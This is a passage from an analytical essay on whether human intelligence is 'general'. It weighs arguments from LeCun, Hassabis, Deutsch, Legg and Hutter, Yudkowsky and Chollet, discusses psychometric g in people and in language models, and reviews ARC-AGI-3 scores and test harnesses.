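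He is right that brains can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions. Suppose, for illustration, that a complete description of a brain's wiring takes 10^15 bits. Then there are at most 2^(10^15) different wirings, each accounting for at most one such function. The exponent in that number has 16 digits, whereas the exponent in the total number of functions has 301,030.

But the same calculation applies to every physical system, including any possible AI. A data centre with a billion times as much memory as a brain could represent at most 2^(10^24) functions. Even a machine that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. So if the argument shows that people are not general, it also shows that no physical system could be.

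Nearly all the missing functions are also useless. Almost none of them has a description much shorter than the full list of its answers, so learning one would require seeing practically all 2^1,000,000 answers. LeCun made a similar point in the interview when he said that every whole number is random except the ones someone can write down. It would be more useful to know how many of the functions with some usable regularity people can learn, which LeCun's count does not measure.

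LeCun's other argument in the interview is more specific to people. He imagines cutting an infant's optic nerve and inserting a device that permanently shuffles the fibres. The brain would still receive the same information, but signals from neighbouring points in the world would arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where cells mostly connect to nearby cells. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

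Nobody has done this experiment, but his prediction is plausible. If it is correct, human vision relies on neighbouring points in the world tending to belong together. An artificial network that connects every input to every unit could learn from the shuffled signals as easily as from normal ones, but on normal images it usually needs more examples than a network with local connections. Human vision is therefore specialised for a feature of nearly every scene a person will ever see, which makes people better at learning from real images but worse at learning from scrambled ones.

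### Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines

Hassabis distinguishes general from universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments. They take general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to mean being able to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They say they are not confusing the two, because they deny that people have either.

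To support his claim, Hassabis says that a general system's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also says that human brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite set of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine.

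Hassabis's argument does not require the brain to look like a Turing machine. The mathematician Richard Elwes (2012) points out in a blog comment, *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*, that his phone doesn't look much like one either, but computing systems beyond a certain complexity can all emulate each other. One reason to think people qualify, at least with some help, is that anyone with patience and an unlimited supply of paper could carry out a Turing machine's rules by hand.

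But very little is needed to be Turing complete. According to Middlesex University's lecture notes *Turing Complete*, a machine needs only a finite set of states and an infinite tape, and a programming language needs only sequences of instructions, conditions and loops. With unlimited memory and time, a home computer from the 1980s would also qualify. So would a computer running only a chess program, since its owner could have loaded a different program. If Turing completeness is the standard for generality, the hardware running a narrow AI is as general as a person.

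Hassabis could answer that he was talking about learning, whereas a home computer needs someone to write its program. Learning is a much better standard, but Turing's result does not show that people meet it, because being able to run any program is different from being able to work out which program a situation calls for.

No computer program can literally learn everything computable. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, we can write another that runs the predictor at every step and outputs the opposite digit. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gets every digit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. If human learning is computable, as Hassabis's comparison suggests, the same limit applies to people. Armstrong finds such theorems uninteresting because an intelligence only needs to perform well in most environments, not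 all. That is a sensible response, but it replaces the claim that an intelligence can learn anything computable with a claim about how broadly it can learn.

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the brain is even approximately a universal machine, but they consider the question irrelevant because real people have limited memory, time and attention. Within those limits, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right that assuming infinite resources removes the constraints that make minds differ, since it makes nearly any computer universal. But they compare minds against all possible functions, which also fails to distinguish one mind from another, because every mind covers only a tiny fraction of those functions.

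### Deutsch's universal explainers

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone could understand. He argues that a mind with more speed or memory would have no explanations permanently beyond our reach, because we can use computers and writing to make up for our slowness and forgetfulness. Deutsch thinks that denying this implies that part of the world is inexplicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

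Chess is a weaker objection to Deutsch's claim than to Hassabis's. Carlsen cannot calculate as far ahead as a computer, but people understand how the computer wins, since they built it. Deutsch's claim also doesn't make a home computer general, because he thinks ordinary programs lack people's capacity to create new explanations. He concedes that nobody yet knows how that capacity works.

But Deutsch has to show that people have that capacity without limit, and the universality of computers is not enough to show this. A universal computer could run any program for creating explanations, but human brains may run one that can find some kinds of explanation and never others. The history of science is good evidence that people can explain far more than evolution required, but weaker evidence that they can explain everything, because we would not know about explanations people could never think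 of. LeCun's blind spots are hard to verify for the same reason.

If Deutsch is right, a mind is either a universal explainer or it isn't, and an AI could match people across a long list of tasks without being one. So even if we proved that people are general in his sense, we would learn little about an AI whose only known similarity to people is its range of skills.

### A score across all computable environments

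Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of universal intelligence in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, described by how it chooses its next action from everything it has seen and done so far.
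- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all computable environments, with a limit on the total reward available in each.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer.
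- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity, so simpler environments count more. Suppose an agent earns half the available reward in an environment that takes 10 bits to describe and all of it in one that takes 20 bits. The first environment adds 0.5/1,024 to the agent's score, and the second adds 1/1,048,576. Earning half the reward in the simpler environment therefore counts 512 times as much as earning all of it in the more complex one.

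Legg and Hutter use these unequal weights to avoid the No Free Lunch problem. If simple environments count for more, an agent that looks for simple patterns can score better on average than one that doesn't. Goldfeder and colleagues still call the definition infeasible, because no finite system could have strong ability in every computable environment. This is a good objection to treating the maximum score as an engineering goal. But the formula gives every agent a score, so an agent can have some universal intelligence without mastering every environment.

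Armstrong expects people to score very low. He argues that they would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen Turing machine would do next. People solve many problems when these come in a format that suits human learning, but most computable environments don't come in such a format. He concludes that people are very far from being general intelligences, although people with computers and people in organisations come closer.

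A commenter on Armstrong's post replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict random Turing machines. If so, people would score low compared with an ideal agent, but perhaps not compared with any real one. The formula also gives complicated machines very little weight, so failing to predict them would barely lower people's scores. Armstrong's argument therefore requires that people do badly in simple environments too. They may well do so, because an environment with a very short program could still look like meaningless digits to a person, but Armstrong does not show that they do.

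Nobody can calculate the true score, because K is not computable: there is no general method for finding the shortest program that produces an environment. An environment's complexity also depends on the choice of reference computer, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that this choice can affect the scores so much that the measure becomes subjective. The formula precisely defines success across environments, but the claim that people would score low remains a guess. A low score also would not make people less general than other animals or existing machines.

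### More general than a chimpanzee

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, uses "general" as a comparative term. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but people learn a much wider range of things. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. People have neither instinct, but they can study both structures and design a dam based partly on a honeycomb. Yudkowsky calls whatever makes this possible general intelligence, without assuming he knows how it works.

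Yudkowsky accepts that people are not perfectly general. They learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively the simpler problem. They also cannot reverse a secure cryptographic hash, which scrambles text so thoroughly that nobody can recover it from the result. But he considers it a fallacy to conclude that people are therefore not general at all, just as it would be to conclude that nobody is strong because nobody can lift a mountain.

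The comparison with chimpanzees may be unfair because it uses a list of human achievements. *If Anyone Builds It* instead compares people with other species on what those species do best. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. Neither animal can do what the other does, but people have flown faster and dived deeper than both in machines they designed. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation as something that animals do and people cannot do well, but people have built sonar.

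These examples count the use of tools as part of human intelligence, whereas LeCun's examples mostly concern a brain working alone. Both are legitimate things to measure. But a falcon that could design a submarine would seem far more intelligent than other falcons, even if it still could not swim. Designing tools takes intelligence, and a measure that leaves it out would miss much of what people are good at.

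The supplement also recommends judging generality by how much a mind can learn rather than how much it knows. In its example, two women move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs to visit, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on the routes she knows, but Beth can find her way to places she has never been, avoid heavy traffic or even plan the streets of another town. On this account, people differ from mice because more of their learning is like Beth's. Experiments comparing apes with young children provide some evidence about whether a single ability accounts for the difference.

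The comparative reading is much easier to defend than the claim that people can solve any problem. It is also informative, because people could have turned out to have no wider a range than chimpanzees. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no mature formal theory of generality and that they cannot say how to count environments or challenges. This matters little when one mind has a far wider range than the other, as with people and mice, but much more when each can do many things that the other cannot, as with people and current language models.

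Like Voss, Yudkowsky thinks a mind could be highly general but less capable than a person, perhaps because it lacked the abilities people evolved for running, throwing and outwitting one another. "People are general" is therefore true on the comparative reading, but that does not mean an AI must match people to be general.

### Replacing generality with adaptability

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead of AGI. An SAI could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This is close to the computer scientist François Chollet's measure of skill acquisition, but they object to calling it general and to using people as the benchmark.

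An SAI would not have to be good at everything at once. Its proponents' slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. They expect specialist systems to do better at each task and would combine them where necessary.

The proposal has an advantage over definitions based on present skills, because a list of skills to test would never be complete, whereas researchers can record how long a system takes to learn a new one. But they must still choose which new tasks to use. A system might learn board games in minutes and take years to learn plumbing, and its average speed would depend on how many tasks of each kind were in the test. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks to useful ones but leave it to others to define usefulness, so they have not avoided the problem of choosing tasks.

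Goldfeder and colleagues have not really avoided generality either. Their goal is a system that could learn to outperform people at every human task, and at useful tasks beyond the human range. Such a system could learn more kinds of thing than any person, so on the comparative reading it would be more general than people. They describe people as able to accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is most of what Yudkowsky means by calling people general. They reject the word because people cannot do everything, but their goal requires the kind of breadth that Yudkowsky uses it to describe.

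## Does psychology find a general ability in people?

Psychologists were writing about "general intelligence" more than ninety years before anyone wrote about AGI. They based the idea on correlations between people's scores on different mental tests, which a factor called g summarises. This factor is well established, but it concerns differences between people. Yudkowsky had in mind the range of things people can do when he compared them with chimpanzees, so g doesn't prove that human intelligence is general in his sense, though it may look like proof.

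### Spearman's correlations

The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported these correlations in 1904. He did not want to decide in advance which mental activity counted as intelligence, so he compared several. At a village school, he tested how finely children could distinguish pitches, lights and weights, and compared the results with a ranking of how bright they were at schoolwork. The oldest child also ranked her schoolmates by their common sense outside school. At a preparatory school for boys, Spearman used examinations in classics, French, English and mathematics. Children who ranked high on one measure tended to rank high on others, even for abilities as different as schoolwork and musical talent.

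A correlation measures this agreement. It is 1 if two rankings put everyone in the same order and 0 if one ranking doesn't help predict the other. Spearman's correlation between French and English was 0.67. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two sets of results share, so the two subjects shared about 45% of their variation (0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.45). One online account mistakenly gives this share as 67%, which is the correlation before squaring.

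To see how a general factor is calculated from such numbers, suppose a class takes three exams. French and English scores correlate at 0.72, French and mathematics at 0.63, and English and mathematics at 0.56. A researcher assumes that a single factor is responsible for all three correlations. Each exam then has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two exams is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for French, 0.8 for English and 0.7 for mathematics fit exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of each loading is the share of the variation in that exam's scores that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for French, 64% for English and 49% for mathematics, or about 65% on average.

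This fit is weak evidence, because three loadings were chosen to match only three correlations. Four examinations have six correlations but only four loadings, so a single factor may not fit them. Spearman found that a single factor did not fit closely related subjects. The ability common to his two Latin tests overlapped by only 74% with the ability common to his two French tests, and the rest was specific to each language. Later researchers therefore placed narrower factors, such as reasoning and acquired knowledge, beneath the general one.

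In modern test batteries, the average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation. The factor does not depend much on the choice of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites work in which general factors from independently constructed batteries correlated at more than 0.95. Psychologists have found the general factor in many cultures, and it predicts how people do in education and at work.

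### What could produce the factor

Spearman thought that g measured a kind of "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*. Later psychologists have proposed that it measures processing speed or the efficiency of the nervous system. On all of these accounts, people use one underlying ability for every mental task, and some people have more of it than others.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any such ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small processes, that people vary independently in each of them, and that every test uses 50 processes at random. Two tests will then share about 25 processes, half of those each one uses, so they will correlate at about 0.5, which is close to the figure for real tests. But in a battery of ten tests, there is only about a one in ten chance that even one process is used in all of them. The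 general factor would account for about half the variation, although no ability in the mind would correspond to it.

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is a more recent account of this kind. For instance, someone who is easily distracted may do worse at arithmetic, vocabulary and puzzles, because all three require attention. But each test also uses other processes, and these may link other groups of tests.

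Van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities become correlated because they strengthen each other as a child develops. A girl who reads well picks up more words, and a larger vocabulary makes the next book easier. Reading may then help her follow word problems in mathematics. Even if children's abilities were unrelated at the start, a child who got ahead in one would tend to get ahead in the others.

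Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. Thomson and the later critics accept the pattern, at least in a limited form, but deny that such a capacity exists. The correlations alone cannot settle whether it does, because all three explanations predict them. Spearman himself left room for doubt when he attributed the correlations to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

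### Why g does not measure range

A population could have a wider range of abilities than any real person and still show no general factor. If everyone in it were equally able at everything, each speaking six languages, designing bridges and learning any new game in an afternoon, they would all get the same marks on a battery of tests. Calculating a correlation means dividing by how much the scores vary, and these scores would not vary, so there would be no correlations and no general factor.

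The psychologist would again find no factor in a population whose members can only count to ten, all equally well. The analysis uses only the differences between individuals, so it could not distinguish the most versatile population from the least versatile one. For the same reason, adding ten points to everyone's marks in French and English would not change the correlation between them.

A strong general factor can also occur in something very narrow, such as a set of pocket calculators, which do only arithmetic. If some of them have failing batteries, those calculators will make more mistakes at addition, multiplication and square roots. Scores on all three tasks will then rise and fall together, producing a very strong general factor.

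Animal studies raise the same difficulty. Researchers have reported general factors in mice, dogs, deer and orangutans. Burkart and colleagues' 2017 review, *The evolution of general intelligence*, discussed whether such factors reflect a real capacity in many other species, a question also debated for humans. If having a general factor made a species general, mice would be general too, and the factor could not explain why people can learn so much more than mice.

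g may still be relevant. If it reflects one ability that people use on every kind of problem, that ability may help explain why people can solve such a wide range of problems. But the explanation would depend on what the ability does, and would still hold if everyone had the same amount of it.

### Special-purpose abilities and general learning

Psychologists also disagree about whether the mind has any general-purpose learning abilities. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argue that broad problems are much harder to solve than narrow ones, and that natural selection therefore builds minds from many special-purpose mechanisms. A mechanism for choosing food, for example, can rely on facts about food that would be useless for choosing a friend. For the same reason, a learner does better when it expects the regularities its problems have.

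The psychologist Howard Gardner also thinks that people are predisposed to perform a number of specific intellectual operations, and rejects the older picture of a flexible, all-purpose mechanism. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) uses his view to question whether general intelligence is a single real thing. It points out that finding one's way around a cluttered room takes very complex visual processing, but there is no obvious reason to group this with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of general intelligence would exclude a large part of human cognition, while including it would require deciding how much it counts.

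Neither argument shows that people can do only a narrow range of things. Cosmides and Tooby contrast the "dedicated intelligence" of other animals, which suits particular environments, with a human "improvisational intelligence" that can work out what to do in many different ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel keep the term "general intelligence", defining it as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. They deny only that this ability is a single capacity that one number could measure.

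Reading shows how special-purpose mechanisms can have general uses. Writing was invented too recently for natural selection to have built a mechanism for reading it, so readers must be using abilities that evolved for something else, such as recognising shapes and understanding speech. Tasks that look unrelated may also rely on the same ability. A blacksmith and a swordsman both have to correct their movements as they make them, and the cerebellum, a part of the brain, helps them both do this. So even if each mechanism evolved for a narrow purpose, together they could support a very wide range of skills.

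### Testing apes and young children

To find out whether people have a general advantage over other apes, researchers need to give different species the same tests. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. The children could talk but were years away from starting school.

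The battery had 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two quantities was larger, or using a stick to reach something. Six were about the social world, such as following someone's gaze, understanding a hint about where a reward was, or copying a solution. The battery took each participant three to five hours, spread over several days.

Herrmann and colleagues used it to compare two hypotheses. If people simply have more general intelligence than other apes, such as better memory and faster learning, the children should do better on both kinds of task by a similar amount. If people have instead evolved special skills for learning from others and taking part in a culture, young children should be ahead on the social tasks but not yet on the physical ones.

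| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, but the children did far better on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the general intelligence hypothesis. Domestic dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, which is some further evidence that the two kinds of skill are separate.

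The result is less decisive than it seems, because the children beat both ape species on all three causal tasks that required a judgement before acting, such as the one with the noise. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctively human ability may therefore be understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. That ability would be more general than a social skill. They also acknowledge that people designed and ran the tests, and that a different battery could have given different results. They argue against a simple bias, since earlier studies with these social tasks found no sign that animals performed differently with people than with their own species.

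The chimpanzees were also much older than the children, at ten years on average, so the children had matched them on physical tasks in about a quarter of the time. A general advantage in learning might not show up in a child's scores at two but could still put her far ahead at twenty. Herrmann and colleagues had good reason to test children so young, since they wanted to exclude the effects of schooling. But nearly all the tasks measured what the children could already do, so the study is better evidence against a general advantage in present ability than against one in learning.

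### How much of human range belongs to culture?

Herrmann and colleagues accept that human adults have many skills that apes lack. They think that early social skills act as a "bootstrap" for the others. Children learn a language from the people around them, pick up practical skills from experts, and in many cultures go to school to learn writing and mathematics. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills. Seed and Tomasello (2010) likewise connect people's unique cognitive skills, which add to abilities that all primates share, with the development of a cultural way of life.

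If this is right, a list of human achievements exaggerates what an individual mind can do. A woman who divides a restaurant bill on paper uses numerals and a method of division that other people invented over many centuries. She probably would not have invented either herself. Krakauer argues that writing, mathematics and science appeared after the human brain had stopped evolving substantially, so better brains cannot explain them. He considers intelligence a property of people together with their tools, and compares testing an AI model without its usual tools to testing a literate person without letting her write anything down.

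Examples such as the submarine and the space probe are therefore evidence about people together with their accumulated knowledge. Nobody could design either one starting with no metallurgy and no mathematics. But the premise that people have general intelligence is usually about individuals, so it needs evidence about what one person can do or learn.

But culture cannot be the whole explanation, because other animals do not gain nearly as much from it. The apes in Herrmann and colleagues' study had grown up in close contact with people, but copied the demonstrated solution only 7 to 10% of the time. A human baby will learn the language, tools and customs of any society it grows up in. This very wide ability to learn belongs to the individual, even though the knowledge comes from others. It may also depend on specialised social skills. If so, a mechanism that evolved only for learning from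 other people could make a person general in what she can learn.

### A general factor in language models

Researchers have recently looked for a general factor in language models, which are trained on a large part of what human cultures have written. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) treated models like people taking a battery of tests. They collected scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The twelve tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge.

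Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Both figures are higher than for people. Ilić and Gignac suggest this is partly because the tests were more reliable, since a model can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired. The battery was also narrower than a good human one (it had no spatial tasks, for example), and similar tests tend to correlate more strongly. Narrowness is probably not the full explanation, because even the verbal parts of a standard human IQ battery correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

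Two studies from 2026 found the same pattern in other collections of models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Krakauer assembled scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 that had results on all five of his main benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. Part of that figure reflects progress, since newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. When he removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%.

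Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability", a neutral term that leaves open whether it is intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai had earlier proposed that "AGI" should mean this pattern of positive correlations, whatever the level of ability. But they also thought that a test of intelligence has to be new to whoever takes it, and that models might be showing achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training.

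Ilić and Gignac illustrate the difficulty with Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman objected that IBM had designed it to answer *Jeopardy!* questions. He proposed giving such systems a specially written battery of IQ tests, without letting engineers add data or methods afterwards. Ilić and Gignac think that current models may partly meet this standard, because developers know they should not train a model on the benchmarks used to evaluate it. But the models often fail to apply what they have learned to new cases.

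Finding a general factor does not show whether the tests measured intelligence or achievement. Spearman's French and English scores came from school examinations, which test achievement, yet they still produced a general factor. He had to adjust the boys' positions for age to estimate what he considered their native capacity from what they had learned so far. Researchers have not agreed on a similar adjustment for models trained on different amounts of text.

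A general factor in models is still useful because it shows that a model's score on one text-based benchmark is a good guide to its scores on others, at least among tests like these. It also suggests that many benchmarks largely measure the same thing, a point made in the neuropsychological study, so adding another similar one would tell us little. Researchers can also look for what causes the factor. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, tended to score higher on it, with a correlation of 0.54. Most of the gain came below about ten billion parameters. Size is therefore one possible common cause of good results, but far from the only one.

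Krakauer also looks for specialisation by removing the factor from his five benchmarks. The remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24, which he takes as a sign that models trade some abilities off against others. But the method itself produces much of this pattern. Removing the common part of five roughly equally weighted scores leaves remainders that add up to about zero for each model, so a model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on another. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −0.25 whether or not there are any trade-offs. The way the benchmarks group is more informative, with competition mathematics grouping with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code.

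Krakauer also reports that the factor weakened as developers began to specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven from the following six months. He gives 64% for later models, but that figure is based on only four models and a smaller set of benchmarks. Between the first two periods, the average score rose from 59% to 80%. This rise may explain some of the decline in the factor, because scores near the maximum leave less room for models to differ. If every model answered every question correctly, the factor would disappear, as it does in the imaginary population of equally able people.

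Krakauer concludes that AI is not developing towards AGI in the psychometric sense. That may be true, but the psychometric sense applies to a population of models. A single model has no correlations between its scores, so the general factor cannot measure how general that model is.

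## Does performing like a person show what makes people general?

A woman who can cook, drive, keep accounts and play the violin had to learn each of these skills, and she could have learned many others instead. Her skills are therefore good evidence of a general ability to learn. A language model may have skills in far more subjects, but its developers trained it on text that already covered those subjects, so its skills are weaker evidence that it could learn something new.

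The argument from people to AGI assumes that people are general because of the breadth and depth of their abilities. If they are general because they can learn, a machine could match everything people can do and still lack that ability.

### Sutskever's claim that people are not AGI

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that "a human being is not an AGI". He thinks pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text, encouraged people to imagine AGI as a finished mind that can already do every job, because more pre-training makes a model better at nearly everything. In his view, people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and they rely on continual learning to make up for it. Sutskever would rather build something like a brilliant 15-year-old,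 who knows very little but could become a programmer or a doctor.

Sutskever objects only to defining AGI by what a mind can already do. He thinks people learn far better than the models of the time did. His view of people is almost the opposite of LeCun's, even though his objection sounds like LeCun's claim that human intelligence is not general.

His remark is a problem for the argument from people. If being general means already having the skills for every job, people are not general, and the argument's first premise is false. If it means being able to learn those skills, people may well be general, but a list of things a model can do is not enough to show that the model is general too. Chen and colleagues can consistently reply that they require neither, only sufficient breadth and depth of ability, which an ordinary adult already has. But adults acquired those abilities by learning,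 so we can't tell from the human example whether the abilities or the learning made them general.

Sutskever illustrates the difference with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solving every problem and memorising every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the second student will have the better career, because whatever helped her learn quickly will help her with other things. Models are a more extreme version of the first student, since developers collect every programming problem they can find and generate variations. Sutskever thinks this could explain why a model can do well in tests but behave strangely in use. For example, it may introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

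People might learn quickly only because evolution gave them a head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. He remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house. But people also quickly and reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us. He takes this as a sign that people have better learning methods.

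Sutskever may be right, although a programmer may be using much older abilities, such as language, just as a reader does. He also offers no measurements. A fair comparison would have to account for what the person and the model each knew beforehand and how long each practised.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, had already proposed a definition that takes account of both. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. His measure depends on four quantities:

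- Skill is how well the system performs the task after practising it.
- Priors are what the system had before it started, such as knowledge from evolution or from a programmer.
- Experience is what it encountered while practising.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much the situations in the test differ from those in practice.

If we leave out the weights and averages, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

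Suppose a woman and a program learn a new card game and reach the same skill level of 1. The test hands differ from the practice hands to the same degree for both, so each has a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The woman started with little relevant knowledge (0.1) and practised for an evening (0.2), so her score is 1 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The program started with strategies from its programmers (0.3) and played a million hands (0.9), so its score is 1 × 0.6 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9) = 0.5. They play equally well, but on this measure she is four times as intelligent. These numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score.

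Chollet designed the measure so that developers could not get a high score by using built-in knowledge or unlimited data. He gives the example of a simple program that stores situations with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by using the response to the most similar one. With enough examples it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at learning anything else. OpenAI Five is a more realistic case. It beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

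The definition also helps answer an old complaint that critics of AI are unfair. Whenever a program masters something that seemed to require intelligence, such as chess, critics say that it didn't require intelligence after all, but we would still call a human chess champion intelligent. Chollet thinks the difference is justified because nobody is born knowing chess. A person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, which she could have applied to many other things. Playing well doesn't show that a program has this ability, because its programmers may have done all the learning themselves.

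Chollet calls human intelligence "general" only "in a limited sense", and compares it to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna, but they can also climb Everest and play basketball. They can't function on Venus or in nearly all the rest of the universe. Human minds have similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route between a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule.

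LeCun cites limits of this kind as a reason to stop calling people general. Chollet keeps the word but ties it to the range of tasks that people can take on, because he thinks we can't yet assess any other. On his account, a human-like AI could be general in the same limited sense as people, but it would have to be able to learn new skills across that range about as efficiently as they do, not just have the skills already.

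Intelligence may not be only a matter of learning. Someone with a brain injury may be unable to form lasting new memories but still reason well about whatever is in front of her. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. Chollet says that his definition is not the "one true" one, and that he wanted a definition researchers could use to build tests.

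### How ARC-AGI-3 tests learning

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consisted of small puzzles on coloured grids, in which the solver had to work out a rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, believes that developers' training data eventually covered puzzles like these so densely that models hardly needed to adapt. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 in which the model's reasoning matched numbers to colours exactly as the benchmark does, although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours.

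ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players would need only basic ideas about objects, space, physics and agents. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

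The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. The foundation divides the baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The foundation limits the extra credit for beating the baseline and gives later levels more weight.

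The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The foundation dropped games that fewer than two people completed, so the benchmark contains only things some people can learn in about 20 minutes. That is reasonable for comparing machines with people, but the benchmark can't measure how much people are unable to learn.

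Models improved very quickly on the official test:

| Model | Date | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | With OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The first figure, the best at the benchmark's release, comes from the April revision of the foundation's paper.

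### Why Astra has two scores

The last two rows differ mainly in what the model could remember, which depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model writes down. The other harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using earlier work. A model on the standard harness is a little like a person who forgets, after every move, whatever she hasn't written down.

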